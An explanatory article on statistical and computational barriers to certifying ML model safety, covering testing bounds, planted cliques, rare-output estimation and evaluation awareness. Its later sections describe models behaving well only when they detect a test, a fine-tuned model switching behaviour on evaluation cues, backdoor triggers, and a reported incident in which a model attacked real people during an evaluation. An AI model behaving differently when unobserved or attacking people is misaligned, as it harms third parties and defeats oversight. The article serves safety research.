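# Statistical and computational barriers to guaranteeing safe model behaviour

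## Two kinds of limit: too little data and too little computing

A safety guarantee for a machine-learning model is a claim about its future behaviour backed by a proof or a stated level of confidence, for example that a chatbot will not explain how to make a nerve agent or that a driving system will not mistake a white lorry for open sky. Researchers in statistics, learning theory and cryptography have shown that two kinds of barrier prevent some of these guarantees. A statistical barrier exists when the available data fit both a safe and an unsafe answer, so no algorithm, however powerful, can tell which is correct. A computational barrier exists when the data or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) do determine the answer, but no efficient algorithm can find it. A better algorithm or a much faster computer might one day overcome a computational barrier, but neither can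 overcome a statistical one.

Cryptography has a clear example of each limit. A one-time pad encrypts a message by adding a random secret bit to each of its bits. The sender and receiver share these secret bits and use them only once. If an eavesdropper intercepts an encrypted 1, the message bit was 0 if the secret bit was 1, and 1 if the secret bit was 0. The two cases were equally likely. The same is true of each bit in a longer message, so the intercepted text fits every message of that length equally well. Claude Shannon published a proof in 1949 that no amount of computing can recover any of the message without the pad.

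Ordinary encryption, such as a bank's website uses, protects a long message with a short key, often of 256 bits. If the message is at least a hundred or so letters of English, almost certainly only one of the 2^256 possible keys decrypts it into readable text. An eavesdropper who intercepts the encrypted text therefore has enough information to determine the message. But trying every key would take around 10^77 attempts, and nobody has published a much faster method.

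### What a guarantee can promise

The most demanding form is an every-input guarantee, which states that the model behaves acceptably on every input in a specified set. The guarantee is not probabilistic, so a single counterexample refutes it.

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, an idea that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's error rate on a stated distribution of inputs is at most ε. The ε allows for inputs on which the model may still fail, and the δ allows for an unlucky draw of examples. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, a developer who follows the procedure has at least a 95% chance of getting a model that fails on no more than one input in a thousand. The guarantee no longer holds if the inputs start to come from a different distribution, and it does not identify which inputs fail. For a service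 that handles a billion requests a day, it also allows a million failures daily, which may or may not be tolerable depending on what a failure involves.

Under an adversarial guarantee, nobody with specified powers, such as a given amount of computing time, number of queries or knowledge of the model, can make the model misbehave, except with small probability. An attacker with unlimited computing and full knowledge of the model will find any failing input that exists, so a guarantee against such an attacker is as demanding as an every-input guarantee. If the attacker's computing is limited, the guarantee can hold even if failing inputs exist, as long as they are too hard to find. Even this limited guarantee implies a low failure rate on ordinary traffic, since otherwise an attacker could cause a failure by sending a few thousand ordinary requests. Some adversaries supply training data or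 the trained model itself instead of choosing inputs. They may have planted a backdoor in the model, which is a hidden condition that changes the model's behaviour on inputs that meet it.

### What the tester can see

A tester with black-box access sees only a model's answers to queries, while a tester with white-box access also sees the weights. Access to the weights can turn a statistical barrier into a computational one.

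A model might accept prompts of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, and misbehave on at most one of the 10^5000 possible prompts. Suppose a tester with black-box access tries a billion prompts and finds nothing wrong. The answers are consistent both with a flawless model and with one whose only flaw is on an untried prompt, so no analysis of them can tell the two apart. If the tester also has the weights, which determine the model's behaviour on every prompt, an unlimited computer could check all 10^5000, so the only remaining obstacle is computing.

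In general, with white-box access to a fixed model, any question about how it responds to a finite set of inputs becomes a question of computing power. This isn't true of questions whose answers lie outside the model, such as which prompts users will send next year or what they really wanted. If a system can run with no limit on time or memory, some questions about it are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly on every input, however long it runs.

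### When the data fit both answers

Most proofs of statistical barriers use a two-world argument. In one world the model is safe and the tester's data follow a distribution P, while in the other the model is unsafe and the data follow a distribution Q. The tester applies some procedure to the data to decide whether the model is safe. This procedure has probability a of a false alarm in the safe world and probability b of a miss in the unsafe one.

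The total variation distance between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. "The procedure returns the verdict *unsafe*" is such an event. It has probability a under P and 1 − b under Q, and these two numbers can differ by at most TV(P, Q). Rearranging gives

a + b ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q).

If the distance is 0.1, the two error rates add up to at least 0.9, so one of them is at least 45 per cent, hardly better than a coin toss. The derivation does not depend on how the procedure works, so the limit applies to human judgement, a neural network or a computer of any size.

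Suppose the unsafe model fails on one request in a million and the tester draws 100,000 requests at random. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 0.905, so about nine times in ten the test results look the same as a perfect model's. TV(P, Q) is then about 0.095. More tests of the same kind do help here. After five million, the chance of having seen no failure is under 1 per cent.

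More tests do not always help. If a model behaves well until a certain date and badly afterwards, and the tester runs every test before that date, P and Q are identical however many tests there are. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, and this model's safety is not identifiable from such tests. The tester needs something else, perhaps a test with a falsified clock or access to the model's weights.

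### How many examples learning takes

The sample complexity of a task is the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence, regardless of computing power. When the task is to sort inputs into two groups, such as "safe" and "unsafe", this number depends on how flexible the learner's classifiers are.

The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size d of the largest set of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Classifiers that draw a cut-off on a line and label everything to its right "unsafe" have d = 1, because they can label a single point either way but can never label the left of two points "unsafe" and the right one "safe". Classifiers that mark off an interval have d = 2, and those that compare a weighted sum of m features with a threshold have d = m +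 1.

If some classifier in the class labels everything correctly, a PAC guarantee takes a number of examples of the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε,

and for the least favourable distribution no learner can manage with substantially fewer. With 1,000 features and a target error rate of 1 per cent, that comes to something like 100,000 examples, give or take a constant factor. If no classifier in the class is perfect and the aim is to come within ε of the best one, ε² replaces ε in the denominator and the bill rises to ten million.

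The d/ε term comes from extending the two-world argument to many worlds. The argument uses d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. One of them has nearly all the probability, and the rest share a total of 4ε evenly. Each of these rare inputs may be safe or unsafe, and seeing one gives no information about another. A learner that has seen fewer than half of the rare inputs has to guess the labels of the others, which have a total probability of at least 2ε. It guesses wrong half the time, so its error rate is about ε. To see half of the rare inputs, the learner needs at least (d − 1)/2 draws that land on them, and only a fraction 4ε of all draws do, so it needs roughly d/(8ε) examples in total.

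The bound holds even for the least favourable distribution, and for neural networks with billions of weights it usually requires far more examples than the networks turn out to need. It also counts only examples and leaves out the computing needed to find a classifier that fits them, and the amount of computing can be prohibitive. Logical formulas of moderate size have a moderate VC dimension, so a moderate number of examples contains enough information to learn them. But Valiant and Michael Kearns proved around 1990 that an efficient method for learning them could be used to break RSA, a widely used encryption scheme.

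### When the answer is there but out of reach

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the input size n (polynomial time). For n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. The definition is crude, because it counts an algorithm that takes n^100 steps as efficient even though it is useless in practice. But the definition is convenient for proofs, because it does not depend on the make of the computer and an efficient algorithm that calls another efficient algorithm is still efficient.

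Researchers can rarely prove that a useful problem has no efficient algorithm, so they link problems to one another by reductions instead. A reduction from problem A to problem B is an efficient method for turning any instance of A into an instance of B whose solution also solves the original instance. An efficient algorithm for B would therefore give one for A, so if A is hard, B is too. The Kearns and Valiant result has this form, with RSA as problem A. Every chain of reductions starts from a hardness assumption, an unproved statement that a particular problem has no efficient algorithm.

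A hardness result can concern the worst case, where every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs, or the average case, where every efficient algorithm fails on typical inputs drawn from a stated distribution. NP-hardness concerns the worst case. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. If checking neural networks for some fault is NP-hard, and NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms, then no efficient checker handles all networks. The networks that companies train might still be easy to check. An average-case result about those networks would be a much more serious barrier, but proving it would need a stronger assumption.

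Cryptographers need average-case hardness, because a cipher that resists attack on only a few keys leaves most users unprotected. Their minimal assumption is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. The standard example is multiplication, which benwr (2026) also uses in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. As benwr stresses, these failed attempts don't prove that no fast way exists. A proof that any one-way function exists would also settle the field's most famous open question, whether P equals NP, which asks if every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

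Cryptographers use one-way functions to build pairs of data sources that are completely different but computationally indistinguishable, meaning that no efficient test can tell them apart. More exactly, for every efficient test T, the probability that T outputs 1 differs between the two sources by a negligible amount, one that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of the problem size. Total variation distance is the largest difference in this probability over all tests, efficient or not.

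A pseudorandom generator shows how much statistical and computational limits can differ. It is an efficient program that stretches, say, 256 random bits into a million bits that look random. It can produce at most 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings, so a tester with unlimited computing power could check a string against the full list of outputs and tell the generator from true randomness almost without error. But if the generator is good, efficient tests do almost no better than guessing. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved in 1999 that such a generator can be built from any one-way function.

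The two-world inequality also applies when computing is the limit. If a safe and an unsafe model produce computationally indistinguishable data, then a + b is at least 1 minus a negligible amount for every efficient tester. A tester with unlimited computing might make no errors.

### A hidden clique

The planted clique problem can present either kind of barrier, depending on the value of a number k. It starts with n people, and a coin toss for each pair decides whether they know each other. Then k of the people are picked at random and all introduced to one another. In graph theory, the people are vertices, the acquaintances are edges, and the k people form a planted clique, a clique being a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. The task is to find the clique, or just to tell whether one was planted, given only the finished graph. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein,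 2025), a survey of such problems, divides the values of k into impossible, hard and easy ranges.

Cliques also arise by chance, and the biggest one in a large random graph has close to 2 log₂ n members. For n = 10,000 the formula gives about 27, though it is exact only in the limit and the true figure at this size is nearer 21. There is a statistical barrier to finding a smaller planted clique, because no method can pick it out from the accidental ones.

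If the planted clique has more than about 27 members, it is the only clique of its size, and exhaustive search will find it. There are about 10^80 sets of 27 people out of 10,000. Dropping a set as soon as two of its members turn out to be strangers reduces the number to visit to about 10^20. The running time grows as n raised to a multiple of log n, which computer scientists call quasi-polynomial. This is faster growth than any fixed power of n, but far slower than 2^n.

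Fast methods start to work when k is of the order of √n, which is 100 here. Counting acquaintances shows why. Each person knows about 5,000 others, with a standard deviation of 50, and belonging to a clique of size k adds about k/2 acquaintances. In a clique of 50, each member gains only 25, half a standard deviation, which is too few to stand out, but members of a clique of several hundred do stand out. In the late 1990s, Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov found smaller cliques by using an eigenvector of the matrix that records who knows whom, which combines the weak evidence from all the vertices.

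These round figures are slightly misleading: they put a clique of 50 in the gap between 27 and 100, where the data are sufficient but no efficient method applies. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, note that an earlier method works from about 0.61√n, and they present one that works from 0.332√n in roughly n^2.37 steps. For 10,000 vertices, these thresholds would be 61 and 33. Their theorems concern the limit of large n and don't guarantee these thresholds at 10,000 vertices, but a clique of 50 is still not a clear example of hardness. The gap becomes clear only as n grows, so the table follows a clique of size n^0.4, which grows more slowly than √n.

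| Vertices (n) | Largest chance clique, about 2 log₂ n | Planted clique, n^0.4 | Reach of the Kunisky–Mao method, 0.332√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 27 | 40 | 33 |
| 100 million | 53 | 1,585 | 3,320 |
| 1 trillion | 80 | 63,096 | 332,000 |

One way to push the constant below 0.332 is to guess a few members of the clique and keep only the people who know all of them. Each correct guess halves the crowd and leaves the rest of the clique intact, so the clique becomes easier to see. But each extra guess multiplies the number of combinations to try, and each halving of the constant raises the exponent of the running time by about one. For a clique of size n^0.4, the constant would have to keep shrinking as n grows, so the exponent would keep rising and the method would no longer run in polynomial time.

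The planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can find planted cliques much smaller than √n. It is unproved, but mathematicians have shown that several broad families of algorithm fail in this range. Wein concentrates on algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data (a count of triangles is a polynomial of degree three), which include many of the best methods for problems of this type. The conjecture has many versions, which differ in whether the algorithm must find the clique or only detect it, and in whether it must succeed almost always or only occasionally. Hirahara and Shimizu (2024) proved in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* that most of these versions are equivalent.

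One version of the planted clique conjecture is almost a definition of indistinguishability. As formulated in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026), the conjecture is that for some clique size n^δ, with δ below one half, no algorithm within a certain time limit (somewhat above polynomial, well below exhaustive search) outputs 1 on graphs with a clique and on graphs without one with probabilities more than 1/3 apart. The raw graphs can offer only this weaker sort of indistinguishability, in which the gap is not negligible, because planting a clique adds edges. In a graph with 10,000 vertices, a clique of 50 adds about 600 edges, against a chance variation of about 3,500, so counting edges alone gives an advantage of about 7 percentage points.

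Such gaps also appear outside artificial puzzles. Wein describes one in sparse principal component analysis, which looks for a direction that involves only a few of the many variables and along which the data vary unusually. When the signal is of intermediate strength, exhaustive search finds the direction but no known efficient algorithm does. Gaps like this are typical when the number of unknowns grows with the amount of data, and they tend to disappear when the number of unknowns stays fixed as the number of samples increases.

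### Four questions to ask of a barrier

These examples suggest four questions for any claim that a safety guarantee is out of reach.

1. Would unlimited computing remove the barrier? It would expose the message under ordinary encryption, and the planted clique in the hard range. It would do nothing for the eavesdropper on a one-time pad.

2. Would more data of the same kind remove it? For the model that fails once in a million requests, yes. For the model that waits for a date, no. More data can sometimes remove a computational barrier as well. Given 14 independent random graphs on the same 10,000 people, with the same 50 people planted as a clique in each, one need only keep the pairs who know each other in all 14. Hardly any pair outside the clique survives, and the 50 are in plain view.

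3. Would a different kind of data or access remove it? A falsified clock might expose the model that waits for a date, and the key opens either cipher. The weights turn the search for one bad prompt among 10^5000 from a statistical problem into a computational one, which is progress only if the computing is feasible.

4. Which unproved assumption does the barrier rest on? The two-world inequality is a theorem and needs none, though anyone who applies it still has to show that the two worlds really do produce similar data. A computational barrier almost always rests on at least one assumption, and such assumptions can fail: in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption in use on the internet.

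## Showing by tests that a model almost never fails

The simplest evidence for a safety claim is a long run of tests without a failure. Suppose a developer draws n requests at random from a fixed distribution, each independently of the rest, and the model handles them all acceptably. If the model's true failure rate were ε or higher, the probability of such a clean run would be at most (1 − ε)^n. To rule out that failure rate with confidence 1 − δ, the developer needs

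(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ.

Since ln(1 − ε) is never more than −ε, this holds whenever

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε,

and for small ε hardly any fewer tests will do. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the developer needs roughly 3/ε clean tests.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Daily failures at that rate, with a billion requests a day |
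|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 1 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests, but showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many.

The VC dimension does not appear in the formula because the developer is testing one finished model, not choosing from a class. A developer who tests k versions and releases one that passes needs more tests, because each version could have passed by luck. The number required for each version is ln(k/δ)/ε, which for 1,000 versions and a failure rate of one in a million is 9.9 million tests instead of 3 million. If the developer tests only one version and it fails once, supporting the same claim takes about 4.7 million tests in all. Retraining to remove that failure produces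 a new model, which needs a full set of fresh tests.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. At one billion, a model that fails once in a million queries would fail 1,000 times daily. If a single failure would be a disaster, the developer needs a good chance of having none. To show with 95% confidence that a model has a 95% chance of getting through a year without a failure, the developer would need about 58 years' worth of queries with no failures.

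### Why cleverer analysis does not help

The two-world argument shows that no other analysis of the same tests can do better. If the faulty model differs from a flawless one only on a fraction ε of requests, all n tests miss the difference with probability (1 − ε)^n, so the false-alarm and miss probabilities satisfy

a + b ≥ (1 − ε)^n.

A tester who never rejects a flawless model has a = 0 and passes the faulty model with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Counting failures achieves this minimum.

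Testers can also choose requests that they expect to make the model fail, which helps if they know roughly what kinds of requests do so. If the failing requests could be anywhere, as can happen with a backdoor's hidden trigger, choosing does not help, because safe answers don't show testers where to look next.

Aviation engineers have met this limit too. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published a paper on software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. The usual target for such software is less than one failure in a billion hours, and three billion hours of failure-free testing would take one computer about 340,000 years. Running three separately written programs side by side could shorten the testing if their failures were independent. If each program failed once in 1,000 hours, all three would fail together only about once in a billion hours, and testing each one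 for a few thousand hours would seem enough. But Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can establish that degree of independence without doing the testing the scheme was meant to avoid.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a Bayesian argument. Suppose every failure rate is equally plausible before testing. After t hours without a failure, the probability of running another t hours without one is then only one half. Likewise, if a model handles a billion requests without failing, the probability that it will handle the next billion without failing is about one half. A higher probability requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how the engineers built the system.

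Chatbot developers have one advantage over aircraft makers in that a popular service receives three billion requests in a few days. But a person or, more likely, another model has to judge the answers. If an automated judge catches only half of all failures, a clean run of n tests rules out failure rates above 6/n instead of 3/n. If it wrongly flags one acceptable answer in a thousand, three million tests will produce 3,000 false alarms for people to check. No number of tests will reveal a kind of failure that the judge never detects.

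### When the tests differ from real use

So far the tests and the real requests have come from the same distribution. If the distributions differ, the failure rate in use can exceed the failure rate in testing by as much as the total variation distance between them. Without further assumptions, tests can show that the failure rate in use is about one in a million only if that distance is at most about one in a million. If one real request in a hundred is of a kind that the tests left out, the model could fail on every such request, so its failure rate in use could be 1% even after three million tests without a failure.

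Rewording a request can make a harmful answer much more likely, even when the meaning stays the same. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 309 harmful requests and used a language model to write 25 rewordings of each, with the same meaning and no attempt at trickery. They estimated how often several small models would give a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer. The chance rose to 19% for the worst of the 25 rewordings.

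A harder case is a model that behaves well in tests because they are tests. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as a problem of identifiability. An evaluation shows the tester a limited set of interaction histories, which are sequences of inputs and responses. The system's response can depend on both the history and a signal correlated with being in an evaluation, such as the wording of the system prompt. An "alignment hypothesis" describes how the system behaves in every situation. Two different hypotheses are "normatively indistinguishable" if they assign the same probabilities to everything the tester can observe.

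The paper's main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The tester observes behaviour only on a finite set of histories.
- Among the possible systems are some whose behaviour depends on z.
- Two of the possible systems behave identically on every history in the evaluation but differently on some history outside it.

Therefore, no test confined to that evaluation can distinguish these two systems. The probability of any history is the product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the system's responses, averaged over the values of z. Both factors are the same for the two systems, so the observed data have the same distribution however many tests the tester runs.

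The theorem is sound, but its third assumption is almost the conclusion itself, and the proof does not really use the second, which concerns the signal. The signal matters because a system can behave differently in tests and in use only if something in its input differs between them. Evidence of such a signal therefore makes the unsafe member of the pair more plausible, but the theorem gives no estimate of how likely training is to produce that member. Santos-Grueiro also presents the theorem as a conditional result, not as a proof that evaluation is useless.

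The first of two demonstrations accompanying the theorem is a simulated grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping in lava. Every evaluation layout has guardrails beside the lava, but only half of the deployment layouts do. One agent avoids lava everywhere, and another takes risky short cuts when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 evaluation runs, the cautious agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In deployment, the cautious agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%.

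For the second demonstration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to print a "refuse" label when its instructions mentioned an evaluation and a "comply" label when they mentioned deployment. The model labelled every new request correctly when the instructions were worded as in training. When the instructions were paraphrased, it printed the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and two thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. It is easy to train a model to switch its behaviour, but a tester who varied the wording would have noticed that this one often failed to print a valid label. A more capable model might recognise an evaluation from its content, and rewording the instructions would then be a much less effective test.

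The same reasoning also gives testers something to aim for. Santos-Grueiro proves that

V ≤ √(2I),

where V is the total variation distance between the system's behaviour in evaluation and in deployment, and I is the mutual information between what the system sees and which of the two situations it is in. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. If it is 0.005 (in natural units), the two behaviours can differ by at most 0.1.

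The tests do not have to match real use exactly. If test requests are computationally indistinguishable from real ones, and an efficient check can recognise a failure, the failure rates in tests and in use can differ only by a negligible amount. Otherwise, since the model is also an efficient program, running it and checking for failures would be an efficient way to tell the two kinds of request apart. Here a computational barrier helps the tester, which is rare. For a chatbot, recorded traffic probably comes closest to being indistinguishable from real requests. An agent that sends emails or runs commands is harder to test this way, because the tester has to simulate everything its actions affect.

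### Models that suspect a test

Current evaluations seem quite distinguishable from real use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models before their release. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

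This means that testers cannot assume the model treats a test like any other task. But the figure does not show that the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. It also covers only tests, so it does not show that the model can tell them from real use. If the same suspicion also arose in 96% of real sessions, it would not help distinguish them from tests. If it arose in only 10% of real sessions, a model that misbehaved whenever it had no suspicion would fail in 90% of them and in 4% of tests.

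Counting only the runs in which the model doesn't seem to suspect a test helps little. If 10,000 tests without a failure included 400 such runs, those 400 could at best rule out failure rates above about 0.75%, and they might not be typical. A model can also suspect a test without showing it in the text it writes.

Testers need to know how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the document that Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to examine transcripts from automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice that the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. But cheema notes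 that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports that Deckenbach and colleagues fine-tuned models on texts describing evaluation procedures, and that the models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that knowledge of testing can inflate a model's safety score, although it does not show how large the effect is in the most capable models.

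The uncertainty has already affected how a real incident is interpreted. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Newer models behaved better when investigators examined them. Better training and greater awareness of being tested would both fit these results, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

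Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in replications of the incident, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in a test is not comparably strong evidence of safety. The theory of computation has a similar asymmetry. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that watching a program can confirm a violation but can never rule out a future one.

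### Forecasting from near misses

Unlimited computing power would not solve the rarity of failures or the mismatch between tests and use, and neither problem depends on a hardness assumption. More tests of the same kind help with rare failures, but not with a model that behaves differently in tests. Researchers have therefore turned to richer data and to the model's weights, though each of their methods needs an extra assumption.

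A language model usually picks its words at random, so the same query can produce a safe answer many times and then a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. Two queries with elicitation probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹² may both pass a single test. Recording the probabilities instead of passes and failures gives the tester information about near misses, which the simple two-world argument left out.

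The forecast concerns the worst queries in a large deployment. For an elicitation probability p, the method computes a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar maxima, says that the upper tails of many distributions take one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the form called Gumbel, for which the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above ψ is roughly a straight line, aψ + b, when ψ is large. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. To forecast the worst of n queries, they extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, where aψ + b = −ln n.

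Suppose one query in a hundred has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in a thousand has a probability above 10⁻⁴. Going from a hundred queries to a thousand multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase does the same, so the exponent falls to 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 should therefore produce a harmful answer about one time in 60, compared with one time in 10,000 for the worst query in the evaluation set of 1,000.

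The main experiment covered requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because this takes only a single pass through the model. They applied the Gumbel method to between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but some misses were large enough to bring the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

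This method is useful as an early warning, but it is much weaker than a PAC guarantee. The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluations. The method assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data, and that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. If one prompt in ten million always caused a failure, and all similar prompts were harmless, the ten highest scores would almost certainly not reveal it.

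Measuring the probability that a prompt elicits any harmful answer, rather than one fixed sentence, takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sample answers from that version, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. A harmful answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give therefore counts as a thousandth. The average weight over all samples, with harmless answers counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's probability of giving a harmful answer.

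With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. Their brute-force comparisons show why testing only one answer per query can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, choosing the most likely word at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

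The method needs the weights and a reliable judge. It also assumes that the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. If the original fails in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, the estimate will usually be too low, and the samples will not show this.

### Estimating rare outputs from the weights

A more ambitious approach uses the model's weights. Given enough computing power, a tester with the weights could calculate the probability of a given output for any distribution of inputs that the tester can write down exactly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit laboratory in California, set out the problem of estimating this probability with a realistic amount of computing.

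The researchers used transformers (the usual architecture for language models) with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, such as random Spanish words or fragments of Python code. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. The researchers ran the model about four billion times to find the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so few that plain sampling would seldom produce the target token.

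Two of the methods used importance sampling over inputs, guided by the model's gradients, which indicate which changes would make the target token more likely. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, did not have to find any input that produced the target. It recorded the model's internal activations on random inputs, split each one into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. 65,536 real activations thus give about four billion artificial ones, enough to contain events that none of the real samples showed. This works if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts may not be. Butler and Finelli had objected to the same kind of independence assumption in aviation.

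Importance sampling did best overall, followed by quadratic logit decomposition, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton are still more interested in methods that don't search for a failing input, because it can be easy to estimate the probability of failure even when finding a failing input is hopeless. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives one chosen output, but if the outputs behave like random strings, the probability of that output is about 2⁻²⁵⁶. The estimate depends on that assumption, which a model with a deliberately hidden exception could violate without changing the estimate.

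Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which a developer would not have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods on the same benchmark without this adjustment and found weaknesses in both. For the rarest tokens, the input searches often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for these tokens, because the parts it assumes are independent were not.

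Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, generates new ones near them, and repeats. If each step keeps half of the activations, thirty steps reach a probability of about one in a billion. The estimates were less biased than those of quadratic logit decomposition, though more scattered from token to token. The older method's upward bias is an advantage if underestimating a danger is much worse than overestimating it. The new method assumes that the activations follow a particular bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, and some of its worst underestimates occurred where the curve fitted badly.

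The Alignment Research Center has since shown that sampling can be unnecessary for some simple networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. Their algorithm calculates how each layer changes the mean and variance of the inputs, along with higher-order statistics that describe departures from a bell curve, without running the network on any examples. They proved that, for networks of width n and fixed depth, a version of the algorithm reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling if the required accuracy is high enough.

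The algorithm's advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. In networks of width 256, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using as much compute as about 5,700 samples. Sampling with the same compute would nearly always give an estimate of zero. But the accuracy guarantee covers only random weights, and trained weights are far from random. The researchers expect that an extension to trained networks would need a record of the training process as well as the finished weights.

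If such methods worked on large trained models, they might also help with models that recognise tests. Wu and Hilton suggest writing down an input distribution so broad that it gives some probability, however small, to anything the model could meet in use. The tester would then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output under that distribution, defining catastrophe strictly enough that the model could not cause one by accident. Suppose the broad distribution gives every real input at least 10⁻²⁰ of its true probability. A failure rate of one in a million in real use could then be as low as 10⁻²⁶ under the broad distribution, which no feasible amount of sampling could detect. Researchers have so far checked their estimates down to about 10⁻⁹, in transformers with up to four layers.

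## Learning what people want from what they do and say

Testers can count failures only if they can tell a good answer from a bad one. Nobody has written down a rule that does this for everything people care about, so developers mostly infer one from human behaviour. They collect people's actions, or their choices between pairs of answers, and use this data to fit a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. They then train a model to reach outcomes with high numbers. Researchers call this reward learning, and they call the version that uses only actions inverse reinforcement learning.

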